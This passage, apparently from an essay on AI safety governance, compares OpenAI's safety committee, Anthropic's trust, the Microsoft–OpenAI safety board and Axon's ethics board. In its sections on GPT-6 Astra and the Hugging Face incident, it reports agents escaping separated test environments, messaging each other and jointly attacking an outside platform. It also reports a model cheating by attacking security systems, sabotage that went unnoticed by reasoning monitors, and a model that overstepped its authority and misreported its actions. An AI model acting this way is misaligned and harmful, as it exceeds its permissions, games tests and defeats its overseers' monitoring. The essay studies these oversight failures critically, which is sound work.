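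The difference mattered while the committee had four members, because four votes can split evenly. Suppose the committee decides by a majority of all its members, and each member independently approves 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones, as on the board of five.

| Committee | What the majority must do | Good releases that go ahead | Bad releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | Approve the release | 81.9% | 5.1% |
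| Four members | Halt the release | 97.3% | 26.2% |
| Five members | Either | 94.2% | 10.4% |

With four members, five times as many bad releases go ahead if the committee has to vote to stop a release than if it has to vote to approve one. With five members, it makes no difference which rule applies, as long as everyone votes. The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the committee in September 2026, so it now has five members if nobody has left.

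The table assumes a simple majority because the committee's voting rule is not public, and the memorandum doesn't contain one. Under Delaware law, if a board committee's documents set no other rule, a majority of members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Two of five members could then decide at a meeting of three, as on American review boards. Without a quorum, the committee couldn't halt a release.

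### Members who sit on both boards

Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't sit on the company's board. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had to find a second such director by late October 2026. Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy this requirement because the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI until 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

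The committee's other three members sat on both boards in late 2025. If they still do, they are a majority of the five and can approve a release without Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI could let those two block a release together by requiring four approvals, without changing anyone's seat.

A director can sit on both boards without being captured. On safety questions, she has the same duty to the mission in both roles, and the memorandum requires yearly training on that duty. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubts that directors with a role in the business can ignore its potential profits. The critics also point out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent,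 but the company's board decides which of them are.

The committee has some protection from being abolished or weakened. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, and the attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Few corporate committees have an outside enforcer of this kind. But OpenAI doesn't need the attorney general's consent to make such changes. The memorandum also sets no fixed terms for committee members and doesn't stop the nonprofit's board from replacing them. Since most directors on that board also help to run the business, they could replace the committee's members if it became a serious obstacle.

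### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that the company hadn't resisted.

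This is the best evidence that the committee affects releases, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the company never pushes back, the committee may be so strong that nobody wants to defy it, or it may equally be asking only for delays that the company can easily accept. The critics themselves rate OpenAI as compliant with its commitment to let the committee halt releases, but the two requests don't show what would happen if Altman refused one.

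A harder case came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's framework for cyber capabilities. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and then judged those safeguards sufficient. When researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On very hard tasks where the models could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

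Other evidence favoured caution. OpenAI watches for dangerous behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this written reasoning. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so without alerting the monitors. A member who trusted the improved behaviour could reasonably have voted for release, while one who feared that the company was losing its ability to check that behaviour could have voted against.

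*Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* describe what OpenAI tested, concluded and released, but neither mentions the committee or says whether it voted, asked for changes or approved the result. OpenAI chose a compromise between full release and refusal. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features and the public would get the rest. Whoever drafted that compromise had an agenda-setter's power, and the committee may have seen only the finished version.

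The committee also depends on OpenAI for information, since company leaders brief it on safety tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model. The revision explained more fully how the cheating test related to the model's training, and added that a lack of failures in tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A careful member would want those caveats before voting. If the briefings left them out, all five members would have made the same error, and a higher voting threshold would have done little to correct it.

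In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Her team's explanation didn't mention the committee either. The decision is evidence that the company will sometimes hold back a model to its own disadvantage. It reveals little about the committee, which has nothing to block if the company has already decided against a release.

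### The Hugging Face incident

The critics' most serious complaint concerns the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 of them in test environments that were supposed to be separate, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

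Not For Private Gain reconstructs OpenAI's missed chances to stop the attack. Staff noticed agents communicating as early as May. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The monitors that read the models' reasoning hadn't been running on these tests.

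Somebody at OpenAI made a safety decision at each of these points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of them before the attack. If it didn't, a rule requiring OpenAI to tell the committee within a day about certain events, such as agents escaping their test environment, would have given it a chance to act.

The critics also doubt that the committee has the means to oversee this work. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. But under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the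 two disagree. The board can therefore demand investigators, though whether it has done so is not public.

OpenAI has answered some of these criticisms. It had the committee oversee the investigation into the incident and paused some training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it accepted that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models improve. It also maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but the failure occurred in testing, where OpenAI had switched those safeguards off.

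Some of the later changes are more useful. A new model must now pass behavioural tests before OpenAI's staff can use it widely, so the default is to hold it back from wide internal use. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates other software, and warnings go to a person who can stop the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring needs about 20% extra computing. Christiano's appointment gave the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no vote on the company's board.

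OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. It had promised in the old version to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and the critics object that Astra reached that level before the update. If they are right, the company was deciding what counted as sufficient protection while it prepared the model for release, and the committee lacked the written standard it needed to vote on findings.

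The law also cannot enforce everything OpenAI promises. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating this framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework and applies mainly to models the company offers to outsiders. An internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack could fall largely outside it.

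### Formal power and effective power

A body has formal power if its documents entitle it to make a decision, and effective power if that decision holds even when the people it hurts resist. Kolter's testimony is evidence of formal power but only weak evidence of effective power, because the company didn't resist the two delays.

In November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's earlier board voted to remove Altman as chief executive, just enough for the required majority. They stated publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them. No court overturned the vote, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats, though one, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the Safety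 and Security Committee.

The directors presumably expected that OpenAI would continue under a new chief executive. But once the staff threatened to leave, the alternative to Altman's return was a company with almost no employees. Opponents of a board's decision can therefore get it reversed without having votes, if they can make its consequences bad enough.

The crisis is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board blocked a model. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Removing a popular leader also threatens everyone's job and shares, while delaying one model by a month threatens much less. Staff may even support the delay, since some of them will have seen the bad test results. But a long or indefinite refusal could harm the company as much as losing its chief executive, especially if it had promised investors revenue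 from the model.

A board can take precautions that make its formal power more likely to survive. OpenAI's directors gave a one-line reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023, which left employees free to suspect the worst. If a board publishes specific findings, its supporters can use them to defend its decision. It can also arrange for an outside authority to back it, as California's attorney general might now back OpenAI's committee. Imposing short delays helps too, because a company that has accepted several will find it harder to claim that the next one is illegitimate.

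### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Stokel-Walker's description of the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

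A majority of the board therefore answers to the trust, but only by one seat. Suppose the board votes on a contested release. The three directors whom the founders can choose support it, and the four whom the trust chose are inclined to refuse. The founders' side needs to win over only one of the four. If each has an independent 10% chance of changing sides, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. The trust could replace a director who gave way, but probably not before the company had released the model.

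Such a vote might never take place, because the prospectus doesn't specify who decides. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he knew of no explicit rule that the decision goes to the board. Without such a rule, the chief executive could release a model in the ordinary course of business. Directors who disagreed would then have to call a vote to stop him, or threaten to replace him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but couldn't keep him out.

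Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's on safety questions. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission. A director who wants to refuse a release must therefore give some weight to the cost to shareholders. The listing adds many shareholders who did not choose Anthropic for its mission.

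The trust has two strengths. Its trustees are meant to gain nothing from a launch, unlike directors who hold shares or sell to the company. The arrangement is also hard to change, because amendments need the agreement of several parties. But the founders helped to choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. Anthropic could reduce that gamble with a rule that any release above a stated level of risk needs the consent of at least three of the trust's four directors, so that a single defector could no longer decide the matter.

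### Two boards that companies bypassed

A company can also bypass a board by not seeking its approval. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first disputed his account and then confirmed it.

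Keach Hagey adds in her book *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review only when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting. The trial went ahead without anyone having to outvote the safety board or challenge its authority. A small trial may not have looked like a release to the people running it, which is a good reason for a charter to define deployment as any use by people outside the company. A stronger safeguard would be a technical lock that kept the servers from offering a model to outside users until the safety board had recorded its approval. A forgetful or impatient manager then couldn't skip the review.

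Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

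Two-thirds of those voting were opposed, so no plausible threshold would have turned the vote into an approval. But the company could ignore the vote, and it made the announcement anyway. The resignations and the public criticism around them probably achieved more. So a body with no formal power can have some power in practice if the company needs its members' reputations. But members can resign only once, and those who leave have no say in whether the company later revives the project.

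### The four arrangements compared

In the table below, "not public" means the company hasn't published the rule, and "unclear" means public sources don't settle the point.

| Test | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust and board | Microsoft–OpenAI safety board | Axon's ethics board in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety and security in development and release; exact limits not public | The trust chooses directors; the board's role in releases is unclear | Powerful models before release; treatment of small trials unclear | Advice on police technology |
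| Default if the body doesn't decide | Unclear | Unclear | Approval required, but the trial in India went ahead | The company decides |
| Votes needed | Not public | Unclear for releases | Unclear | Irrelevant to the outcome, since votes didn't bind |
| Veto | The committee can halt a release; any member's own veto is not public | No explicit veto over releases | Held by the board as a whole | None |
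| Appointment | Directors of the nonprofit; most also sat on the company's board | Trust appoints four directors; founders control the vote for three | Unclear | Unclear |
| Information | Company leaders brief members; the chair can attend the company's board meetings | Unclear | The companies had to submit models for review | The company chose what to bring |
| Who can overrule or dissolve it | The nonprofit's board can replace members; changes to powers need notice to California | Several parties must agree to change the structure | Unclear | The company could ignore it |
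| Strongest known test | Two formal requests for delay, without resistance | No known contested release | Microsoft bypassed it | Axon went ahead, then paused after resignations |
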